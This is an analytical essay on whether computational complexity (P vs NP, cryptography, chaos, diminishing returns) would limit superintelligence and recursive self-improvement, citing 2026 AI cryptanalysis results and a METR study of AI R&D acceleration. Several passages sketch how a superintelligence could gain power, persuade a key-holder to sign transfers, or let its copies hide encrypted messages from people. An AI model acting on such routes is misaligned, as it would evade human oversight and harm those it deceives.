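Gödel's machine would have been more powerful in one respect, because if it found no proof of a given length, mathematicians would know that none existed. When OpenAI's system fails on a problem, a short proof may still exist. In June, Fortnow wrote on the blog Computational Complexity that for every AI proof there were hundreds of problems on which AI had made no progress. One would expect this mixture of successes and failures from a very good heuristic.

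This is strong evidence that machines don't need P = NP to do creative work at the level of the best mathematicians. It also undermines Wigderson's joke that if P ≠ NP, scientists and mathematicians needn't look for new jobs. It is weaker evidence about fields where answers are hard to check, because in mathematics AI systems can learn from checked proofs and discard the bad ones. But P = NP would also help least in those fields.

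### Fortnow's Optiland

In a 2020 post on Computational Complexity, Fortnow compared his 2009 predictions about P = NP with what computers could already do. He found that machine learning was delivering many of the benefits he had expected. Phones recognized their owners' faces, answered spoken questions and translated between languages, and AlphaFold predicted the shapes of proteins. But machine learning had done little to break ciphers. Fortnow called this world Optiland. In theory it shouldn't exist, because a fast algorithm for every problem in NP would break the ciphers too.

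Fortnow developed the idea in a 2022 article, *Fifty Years of P vs. NP and the Possibility of the Impossible*, but noted that machine learning still failed at adding up long lists of numbers. He also thought computers were a long way from filling in and verifying the details of his informal proofs. In November 2026 he admitted on the Computational Complexity blog that he had failed to imagine AI finding the proofs itself in less than five years.

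Theorists don't have a good explanation for Optiland. It can't be a world where all NP problems are easy on average, because its ciphers rely on problems that are hard on average. In *Rethinking Heuristica* (Computational Complexity, 2024), Fortnow concludes that theorists need a new way to describe the problems people can solve in practice, and says he doesn't even know the right questions to ask.

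Fortnow (2026), in *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?*, offers a partial explanation based on pseudorandom generators, programs that stretch a short secret key into a long string that no fast program can distinguish from coin tosses. With a practical algorithm for NP-complete problems, a learner could read part of the string, find the key and predict the rest exactly. Fortnow proves that an efficient model can't do this. If it predicts the string at least as well as someone who assumes coin tosses, its predictions must be almost the same as coin tosses.

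A trained model can therefore treat what it can't work out as random and still predict everything else well. Smallest-circuit learning would find the hidden rule in both cases, so it would break ciphers, which ordinary machine learning doesn't. Fortnow calls his paper a first step, and it doesn't explain why so much of what people want to predict, such as the next word in a sentence or the shape of a protein, is easier to work out than a cipher.

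Fortnow sees few remaining uses for P = NP, but on 3 December he wrote on Computational Complexity that he would still prefer P = NP with an efficient algorithm. He argued that it would speed up work such as curing diseases "without the angst of LLMs that might rise up against us". Gasarch commented that civilization would first have to get through a period of broken ciphers, and doubted that it would do so in good shape. Fortnow's hope also depends on people using the algorithm only to answer their own questions. Although a SAT algorithm has no goals, engineers could build it into an AI agent that has them.

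## What would follow if P did not equal NP

P ≠ NP alone would not guarantee that today's ciphers are safe from a superintelligence, even though a fast algorithm for every problem in NP would break nearly all of them. P ≠ NP implies that every fast program for SAT fails on some formulas, but an attacker who wants to read someone's email may never encounter those formulas. A cipher needs problems that are hard for typical keys, and its users need a quick way to create those problems together with their solutions.

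### What a secure code needs

Most cryptography depends on one-way functions. Multiplying two large prime numbers is a well-known candidate, because it is easy to do and seems hard to undo. Lecture notes from the University of Amsterdam define a function as one-way if a program can compute it in polynomial time, but no polynomial-time program, even a randomized one, that is given the function's output for a random string of n bits has a reasonable chance of finding an input that produces that output. A chance is reasonable if it shrinks no faster than 1/n raised to some fixed power.

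One-way functions can exist only if P ≠ NP. Andrews (2011) explains why in *Impagliazzo's Five Worlds*. A program can quickly check whether a proposed input gives the published result, so finding such an input is a search problem in NP, which could be solved quickly if P = NP. But nobody has proved that P ≠ NP is enough for one-way functions to exist.

Suppose a designer builds a code from 3-SAT by choosing a secret assignment as the key and publishing a random formula that the assignment satisfies. The obvious method is to draw clauses at random and discard any that the assignment breaks. Any three variables allow eight possible clauses, and the assignment breaks one. In the other seven, the term for a given variable, either x or not-x, is true four times and false three times. An attacker with a long enough formula can recover the key by counting, because if x appears more often than not-x,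 x is probably true. Better methods hide the key more carefully, but it is still easier to produce hard formulas than hard formulas with a known solution.

### Impagliazzo's five worlds

*A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity* (Impagliazzo, 1995) describes five possible worlds, and theorists still can't prove which one we live in. Impagliazzo assumed for simplicity that people know every fast algorithm that exists, and that every polynomial-time algorithm is fast enough to use.

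| World | What is true there | What a very capable machine could do |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P = NP, or something with the same effect | Find almost any answer that a program can check, and break any code that relies on hard problems |
| Heuristica | P ≠ NP, but NP problems are easy on average | Nearly the same, except on hard instances that are themselves hard to find |
| Pessiland | Some NP problems are hard on average, but there are no one-way functions | Break the same codes, but still fail at many ordinary problems |
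| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but public-key cryptography is impossible | Read messages between strangers, but not between people who already share a secret key |
| Cryptomania | Public-key cryptography is possible | Read neither, if the codes are sound and the devices are secure |

P ≠ NP excludes at most Algorithmica. It is compatible with Heuristica and Pessiland, where codes based on hard problems all fail.

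Impagliazzo explains the differences with a story about a teacher, Grouse, who wants to humiliate the young mathematician Gauss. Grouse has to set a problem that Gauss can't solve and then show the class the answer. In Heuristica, Grouse might need a week to find a problem that would take Gauss more than a day. Likewise, a cipher's users would need about as long to create a key as an attacker would need to break the cipher.

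In Pessiland, Grouse can easily find problems that defeat Gauss, but he can't solve them either. In Minicrypt, Grouse can choose an answer first and use a one-way function to turn it into a problem. In Cryptomania, Grouse and a favourite pupil can talk in front of Gauss and agree on an answer that Gauss can't work out.

Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a way to do this in 1976. Suppose everyone knows the numbers 5 and 23. Grouse secretly picks 6, divides 5⁶ by 23, and announces the remainder, 8. The pupil secretly picks 5, does the same with 5⁵, and announces 20. Grouse then divides 20⁶ by 23, the pupil divides 8⁵ by 23, and both get a remainder of 16, which is their shared number. Gauss has heard only 8 and 20. To find the shared number, he could look for the power of 5 that leaves a remainder of 8. That is easy with 23, but no published method lets an ordinary computer do it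 in a useful time when 23 is replaced by a well-chosen 600-digit prime.

Heuristica might also be less favorable to a machine than the table suggests. The time needed to solve a problem there can depend on how long the problem took to think up, which would not matter in Algorithmica. Suppose solving a problem takes twice as long as thinking it up, and each solution leads to the next problem, so that all the earlier work counts as time spent thinking up the new one. If the first problem takes a day to think up and two more to solve, the second arrives after three days, the third after nine, and the tenth after about 54 years.

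In Pessiland, where one-way functions do not exist, a general method could learn to imitate an unknown program from examples of its inputs and outputs, as long as a computer could generate the inputs efficiently. A machine there could be excellent at learning and at breaking codes but still lack a good way to schedule a factory.

### The clearest case of a ceiling

If one-way functions exist, cryptography is the clearest case where computational hardness would limit any mind. AES, the most widely used cipher for people who already share a key, can use 128-bit keys. Trying all 3.4 × 10³⁸ of them at 10¹⁸ a second would take about 10 trillion years. A machine a billion times faster would still need about 10,000 years, and adding 30 bits to the key would cancel the speedup. If guessing is the best attack, greater intelligence doesn't help, because a wrong key gives no clue about which one to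 try next. But nobody has proved that guessing is the best attack on AES, and a proof that P ≠ NP wouldn't prove it.

The one-time pad is a code that is secure in all five worlds. Two people share a random string of bits as long as their message, and the sender flips the bits of the message wherever the string has a 1. Any message of that length could have produced the encrypted text, given the right string, so the text reveals nothing except the length. No amount of intelligence or computation can recover the message from the text alone. However, the users have to exchange as many secret random bits as they will ever send in messages, and they must never reuse them. Soviet agencies reused some of theirs in the 1940s, which allowed American codebreakers to read part of their traffic.

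Public-key cryptography is more convenient but less certain. In 1995 Impagliazzo called its existence "fragile at best", because every known system relied on factoring or a few closely related problems, and there was no theoretical reason for those to be hard. Shor had just found an algorithm that would solve them easily on a large quantum computer. Cryptographers have since developed systems based on other problems, many involving lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions.

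### How particular assumptions fared in 2026

HAWK was an experimental lattice-based system for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) says an international team developed it to withstand quantum computers. NIST, the US standards agency, was considering it as a standard. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced that researchers using the model Claude Mythos Preview had found an attack that significantly weakened it.

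According to The Next Web's *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms*, the work took the model 60 hours, cost about $100,000 and halved HAWK's effective key strength. Cryptographers usually measure strength in bits, so halving it reduces an attacker's work to roughly its square root. An attack of 2¹²⁸ steps would become one of 2⁶⁴, which a computer running 10¹⁸ steps a second would finish in 18 seconds. PostQuantum.com reported that HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day. No production system was at risk.

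The same project sped up the best attack on a seven-round version of AES by a factor of 200 to 800. The full cipher uses at least ten rounds of scrambling. Even an 800-fold speedup is equivalent to shortening the key by less than ten bits.

On 30 November, Anthropic published a quantum attack on the kind of lattice problem behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two current NIST standards designed to resist quantum computers. The attack's running time grows only slightly faster than a polynomial as the lattices' building blocks get larger. But CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by outside cryptographers, estimates that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of the standards. The standards also gain strength by using more building blocks, not larger ones, so the improved growth rate doesn't apply to them directly.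 Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, reports that the company sees no real-world risk to today's security.

This resembles the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Szeider showed that the refutation does not help with any formula that fits in a computer. *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (许, 2026) reports that Impagliazzo and Paturi, who proposed the hypothesis, joined the team that checked OpenAI's refutation and rewrote it in a more readable form.

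The most consequential discoveries may be unpublished. On 2 December, the US Office of the National Cyber Director, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in use. The agencies judged that these discoveries did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". Their statement calls current AI "Super Intelligence", a much looser use of the term than Bostrom's. The NSA separately urged operators of sensitive government systems to move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. It warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data in the hope of reading it later (Sabin, 2026, *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*).

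The agencies did not name the companies or the affected systems. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to the companies, the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, are unrelated to the lattice papers, and pose no immediate threat to the public. Both companies are withholding their methods and plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had intended. NIST (2026) assessed Anthropic's published results and remains confident in its standards.

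Rumours went further. *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols* (Tangermann, 2026) describes days of speculation about an AI algorithm that could crack public-key systems such as RSA. No company had announced such an algorithm, and the article's headline claims more than the agencies did. Aaronson wrote on 25 November that he was virtually certain the AI companies had one or more major results in cryptography, but he declined to spread unverified details. On 3 December, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. The companies' later statement confirms weaknesses, but these do not necessarily make practical attacks possible.

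Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the NSA also told operators to remove several encryption methods, including some that websites commonly use. The list covers methods that the agency hasn't approved for government use, so it doesn't show which ones the companies have weakened.

None of these discoveries makes P = NP more likely. The attack on HAWK shows that one problem is easier than HAWK's designers thought. Even a fast algorithm for factoring on ordinary computers would probably not imply P = NP, because factoring is probably not NP-complete. One-way functions could still exist too. Levin constructed a function that is one-way if any function is, but it might become hard to invert only at enormous input sizes, so engineers have to rely on more practical candidates that may not be one-way.

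People usually trust a candidate cryptosystem because experts have tried to break it and failed. HAWK had passed two years of expert review, so such failures are now weaker evidence of security than they used to be. Failed attacks by strong AI systems are better evidence. Anthropic told the CIRG cryptographers that it had found no better way for ordinary computers to attack any mainstream lattice system. A superintelligence might still succeed where these models failed. There are probably codes that even a superintelligence couldn't break, but nobody can be sure which ones they are.

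### Limits on prediction

Forecasting has limits that no algorithm can remove. Suppose a system's state is a number between 0 and 1, and each day's number is ten times the previous day's, with the digit before the decimal point dropped. If today's number is 0.314159…, tomorrow's is 0.14159… and the next day's is 0.4159…. The rule is easy to compute, but someone who measures today's number to six decimal places knows nothing about its value six days from now. Measuring it a thousand times more precisely adds only three days. P = NP wouldn't help, because the measurement doesn't contain the missing digits.

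Systems in which small differences grow exponentially are called chaotic, and the weather is the standard example. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that errors in small eddies grow fastest and then spread to larger patterns. He concluded that better instruments might never extend detailed forecasts much beyond two or three weeks. Recent AI models forecast the weather about as well as conventional simulations, or better, and use much less computation, but they start from the same imperfect measurements.

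Computation can also be an obstacle. In an online exchange with gwern from around 2016, lazygraduatestudent, an anonymous complexity theorist, suggests that AI might never predict chaotic systems really well, and that even forecasting how the world will respond to a political manoeuvre might be fundamentally impossible.

Gwern replies with a saying associated with John von Neumann: "All processes that are unstable we shall control." This is partly right, because a small push can have a large effect on a chaotic system. In the 1980s NASA used very little fuel to redirect an old spacecraft to a comet by flying it past the Moon several times. But the engineers had to track the spacecraft accurately and predict what each push would do. Nobody can measure the atmosphere well enough to choose a push that would prevent a particular storm next month.

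The theorist's counterexample is a random position in Go. Go has no instability, but a superintelligence that turned the whole galaxy into a quantum computer might still be unable to work out who wins with perfect play. This is a guess, not a theorem, because the board has a fixed size. Gwern objects that random Go positions don't come up naturally. The theorist agrees that the machine wouldn't need to solve them, because beating humans every time could be enough.

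### Ceilings and power

People take comfort in such limits, concluding that a superintelligence would be safe because humans could keep secrets from it, or that it would be weak because its plans would fail in an unpredictable world.

In a careful version of the argument about secrets, the theorist imagines two people who each have a device that only edits and encrypts text, with a wire connecting the two devices. If the cipher is sound, even a superintelligence can't read their messages without getting at one of the devices, so it is far from omnipotent. Gwern answers that it could send a drone to listen to the keyboard. The theorist replies that people would at least know what to guard. Gwern responds that knowing what to do doesn't mean being able to do it, since investors also know to buy low and sell high.

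The theorist is right that such a machine would not be omnipotent, but it wouldn't need to be. Paoletto, in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, cites IBM's finding that human error causes most data breaches. An AI assistant that already has permission to read its user's messages can do so without breaking a cipher. Secure ciphers would also protect the machine's own secrets, so people might be unable to read encrypted messages between copies of it.

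The argument from unpredictability has a similar flaw. A casino can't predict a single spin of a roulette wheel, but a wheel with one zero gives the casino a 2.7% advantage on every bet, and over a million spins it is almost certain to profit. Governments and companies also gain power without accurate long-range forecasts, by preparing for several outcomes and changing their plans as events unfold. A machine that did this faster and somewhat better than its rivals could gain a great deal of power even if its forecasts for the next year were often wrong.

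The theorist gives a more general reason to doubt that a superintelligence would be far beyond us. A person with pencil and paper can in principle follow any computation, so it may be better to think of such a machine as a very fast human than as a god. But if the person were a million times slower than the machine, as the theorist supposes for the sake of argument, they would need nearly 12 days to follow one second of its thinking. Gwern adds that a chimpanzee could perhaps learn to apply the rules of a chess program, but doing so wouldn't make it think like a person.

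These limits are still useful to people who design systems around them. A bank could require every large transfer to be signed with a key on a separate device. A superintelligence that couldn't break the signature scheme couldn't forge the signature, but it might still persuade the person holding the device to sign. No theorem about computation limits how persuasive a machine can be.

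## Whether rising difficulty would stop self-improvement

I. J. Good's ultraintelligent machine would, by definition, be better than people at designing machines. It could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, a process Good called an intelligence explosion. Critics reply that each improvement may be harder to find than the last, so progress would fade. This is mainly an argument about speed, but if progress faded early enough, superintelligence would never arrive.

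### Naam's arithmetic

The best-known version comes from Naam, in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*. Naam believes digital minds are possible, but not that they would improve themselves explosively, because "most real-world problems don't scale linearly". In computational chemistry, for example, the running time of even the fastest approximate methods grows as the square of the problem's size. If the difficulty of designing intelligence grew at the same rate, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design one 40% more intelligent than itself. The next gain would be 19%, and all the gains together, including these two, would only double the first AI's intelligence.

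These figures follow from a model by Paul Baumbart, one of Naam's readers. In the model, the human team has an intelligence of 1 and the first AI has an intelligence of 2. Designing a mind takes work equal to the square of its intelligence, so the first AI took 4 units. If the team did those 4 units in one round, the AI, which is twice as intelligent, can do 8. That is enough to design a mind of intelligence √8, or about 2.83. The ceiling is 4, because a mind of intelligence 4 does 16 units of work in a round, just enough to design another mind of intelligence 4.

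This ceiling depends on each AI starting its design from scratch. If it could build on the design it already had, it would need to do only the extra work:

| Round | Intelligence, starting from scratch | Intelligence, building on the last design |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 2.83 | 3.46 |
| 2 | 3.36 | 5.08 |
| 3 | 3.67 | 6.80 |
| 4 | 3.83 | 8.57 |

In the right-hand column, intelligence rises by nearly 2 units every round. This progress is steady rather than explosive, so Naam's conclusion about speed still holds. But there is no ceiling, so the machine would eventually pass any given level. Even starting from scratch, an AI that worked twice as long in each round would have a ceiling of 8 instead of 4.

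Naam also gives the example of Intel, where tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processor cores design better processors, which then help design the next ones. This loop never led to an explosion, because the time chips took to double in capacity stayed roughly constant. However, a constant doubling time is exponential growth, so Intel's progress did not fade. Most of the designers were also people, whose brains did not get faster as the chips did.

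### The proportionality thesis

*The Singularity*, a 2010 paper by the philosopher David Chalmers, identifies the assumption that Naam rejects. According to Chalmers, the argument for an intelligence explosion relies on a proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He considered attacking this thesis perhaps the most promising way to resist the argument. If a 10% gain in intelligence led to a 5% gain, then 2.5%, and so on, the total gain would be only about 21%.

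Chalmers nevertheless found the thesis plausible, because the difference in ability between Alan Turing and an average person seems small compared with the difference in what they designed. This is weak evidence, since it concerns one inventor and one step. It is also unclear what "10% more intelligent" means, because intelligence has no agreed unit and is harder to measure than research time.

### A model with two numbers

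Suppose an AI improves itself in steps, numbered from 0. Each step requires c times as much research as the one before, and the system doing the research works b times as fast. If step 0 takes one year, step k takes (c/b)ᵏ years.

| b | c | Length of each step, in years | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 1, 0.75, 0.56, 0.42, … | All the steps together take 4 years |
| 2 | 2 | 1, 1, 1, 1, … | Speed doubles every year |
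| 2 | 4 | 1, 2, 4, 8, … | Speed rises by the same amount every year |

If b is greater than c, the total time is finite, at b/(b − c) years. Otherwise it has no limit. Rising difficulty therefore does not by itself prevent an explosion, because research may speed up even more. Naam's squared difficulty corresponds to the last row, where each doubling of speed takes four times as much work as the one before, so progress slows but never stops.

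No real machine could complete infinitely many steps in four years, so a physical limit would end the process. Exponential growth, as in the middle row, can be slow. A post on the Princeton CITP blog gives the example of a savings account that pays 1% interest.

Naam thought that the difficulty of raising intelligence might grow exponentially with research ability itself. That is steeper than in this model, where the work required grows exponentially with the number of steps. If doubling a speed of s took 2ˢ units of work, going from 10 to 20 would take about 100 years and from 20 to 40 about 52,000, so self-improvement would nearly stop.

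P versus NP doesn't determine b or c. Suppose each step requires a search with ten more variables than the last. Exhaustive search would need 1,024 times as many operations at each step as at the one before, while a method that takes 1.01ⁿ operations for n variables would need only about 1.1 times as many. Both methods take exponential time, so P ≠ NP is compatible with both. P = NP wouldn't guarantee a low c either. If the best algorithm took n¹⁰⁰ operations, going from 100 variables to 110 would multiply the number of operations by nearly 14,000.

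The value of b depends on how much a better AI speeds up research, not on complexity classes. P and NP also concern growth without limit, so they have little bearing on the finite number of improvements between today's systems and a superintelligence.

### Gwern's reply

*Complexity no Bar to AI*, which Gwern wrote partly in answer to Naam, is the source of the weak form of the argument against superintelligence. The weak form is that even the best agent can handle only slightly larger problems than its rivals, for only slightly greater rewards. To conclude that AI will have only small effects, one must also assume that slightly greater rewards make little difference in the long run, and that if each AI makes little difference, so do all of them together. The conclusion depends on all of these premises, and Gwern disputes each one.

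One reply is that Naam's calculation holds computing power fixed, while a capable machine could acquire more. Specialized chips and careful programming can also make one agent thousands of times faster than another, even if the work required grows at the same rate for both. But extra speed helps little when that work grows exponentially, as with the juror's conflicting beliefs.

Another reply is that an agent can often change the problem. Warehouse owners put barcodes on the floor so that robots don't have to recognize their surroundings as a person would. Sorting n items by comparing them takes about n × log n steps, but a program that knows the items are whole numbers from 1 to 100 can sort them in about n steps by putting each into a numbered slot. Machines can also take on tasks that no person would attempt, such as learning to guess where on Earth any photograph was taken.

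Gwern's case is strongest on rewards. Based on their ratings, the chess program Komodo would be expected to score 94% in a single game against Magnus Carlsen at his peak and, ignoring draws, to win 99.8% of five-game matches. Small advantages also accumulate within a single plan. If any mistake ruins a 100-step plan, an agent that gets 99% of steps right succeeds 37% of the time, and one that gets 99.9% right succeeds 90% of the time.

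Improvements can have enormous consequences even when returns diminish. A human has about 113 times as many neurons as a cat, and Gwern doubts that each added neuron brought as much benefit as the last. Yet humans, unlike cats, have transformed the planet. The comparison is rough, because neuron counts are a poor measure of intelligence.

A large population of human-level AIs could also change the world without solving larger problems than people do. Training a human Go champion takes 15 years or more, but copying a champion program takes only another computer. Gwern adds that Good's and Vinge's arguments don't depend on self-improvement continuing forever, only on it ending well above the human level.

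### What readers objected

In a Hacker News discussion of Gwern's essay, one reader pointed out that good heuristics often need data, which can take a long time to collect. Physicists have to wait years for a new particle accelerator, however fast they think. Simulation is a limited substitute, since a single skin cell contains about 10¹⁴ atoms.

This objection rules out infinitely many steps in a finite time. If every step needs a month of experiments, an AI can complete at most twelve a year. But if each step doubled its speed, twelve steps would still make it 4,096 times faster. Experiments would prevent rapid progress only if they took much longer than a month or grew longer with each step. Many AI experiments run entirely on computers, though they can need a lot of computing power.

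Other readers defended complexity theory as a rough guide to difficulty, especially when the results concern typical cases and approximate answers. Gwern seems to go too far in concluding that complexity classes offer little guidance about what agents can do. One reader also pointed out that Gwern wrongly uses quantum computers as an example of better constant factors. Their advantage is a better growth rate, and their constant factors are much worse.

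Another objection is that a human-level AI might be as bad at designing intelligence as people are. If people took 50 years to build such an AI, it might take another 100 years to double its own abilities. In the model, this means c is much greater than b. Gwern's essay does not rule this out, because it criticizes the argument for a limit and does not estimate the speed of self-improvement.

### Evidence on how fast difficulty rises

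Research tends to get harder as a field matures. In 2020 the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb estimated that doubling chip density at the usual pace took about 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. They also found that research productivity across the US economy halves about every 13 years.

Chip density doubled about 21 times in that period, so each doubling took about 14% more research than the last, which gives an estimate for c of about 1.14. Companies had to hire more people to do the extra research, because better chips did little to speed up the people designing them. If chips had done all the research, and doubling their density had doubled the speed of research, b would have been 2, well above c.

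AI software has also improved quickly. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard had halved about every eight months since 2012. Finding c also requires knowing how much research each halving took, which is much less certain. In 2025 Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden assumed that each doubling of total research effort brings between 0.4 and 3.6 doublings of software efficiency, with a central guess of 1.2. If each step doubles efficiency, c is between about 1.2 and 5.7, with a central value of about 1.8. Under full automation b might be 2, which is within the range for c, so these estimates don't settle whether progress would speed up.

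### METR's study of Anthropic

The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

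Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the speed-up in Anthropic's model improvement as 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The published measurement uses Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores. Other ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

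The index also has no natural unit, so "twice as fast" assumes that a point gained at a high score represents as much progress as a point gained at a low one. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers and may not apply to messier work. Other curves also fit the graph. In *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a forum user suggests a one-off jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, combined with progress 1.63 times as fast as before.

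METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it. But researchers also use computing power to test ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that as AI made researchers more productive, the company had good reason to buy more computing power for experiments. Allowing for that brings AI's share below half. This is inferred from a model and the company's incentives, but it matters here because b should include only the speed-up from better AI.

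A twofold speed-up may require much more than twice the research labour. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works this out in stages:

1. Capabilities grow through better algorithms and more training compute. If each used to contribute one unit of progress a year, doubling the total from two to four with no faster growth in compute means that algorithms must contribute three. Under other reasonable assumptions the increase is about 2.5 times. Cotra widens the range to 2–3 times to allow for uncertainty.
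2. Better algorithms require labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour increases, it has to rise by the square of the speed-up, or 4–9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the help from AI must keep growing just to maintain the new pace. After several months, the necessary increase might be about 10 times.

Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times, though people often misjudge their own productivity. Cotra accepts Naam's premise that ideas get harder to find. If her estimates are roughly right, AI's help has so far grown fast enough to offset the rising difficulty.

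In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that METR found no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. But Anthropic redacted the bottleneck analysis and most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying this material could help competitors. Outsiders therefore can't check the part of the study most relevant to Naam's argument.

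### Levels that no system has reached

Even perfect data about the past year would not show that b and c will keep their present values. If b stays at 2 and c starts at 1.5 but rises by 5% with each step, the next six steps would each be shorter than the one before. The seventh would be slightly longer, and later steps would keep getting longer. Someone who saw only the first few steps could easily mistake them for the start of an explosion.

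Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, is similarly cautious about the feedback loop. A twofold speed-up without faster growth in compute is evidence against the view that a shortage of experiments already prevents extra labour from helping much. It doesn't rule out a shortage later, and some new algorithms may work only in larger training runs. Davidson thinks acceleration after full automation has become more likely but "could go either way". Even without that acceleration, he expects automation to make AI progress two to three times faster.

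Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) are more confident in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They infer from METR's estimates that progress is 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help. Less than three months earlier, they had estimated the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%, even with the most aggressive version of their model. This surprise is a reason to take faster progress seriously, but also to distrust precise forecasts from such models.

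Diminishing returns would prevent superintelligence only if they became severe before machines greatly exceeded the best humans in nearly every field. AI systems have already proved theorems that people had failed to prove for decades, so any slowdown in mathematics would begin from a very high level. Progress could slow much earlier in fields that depend on slow experiments or have no clear answers, and METR's data provide little evidence about those fields.
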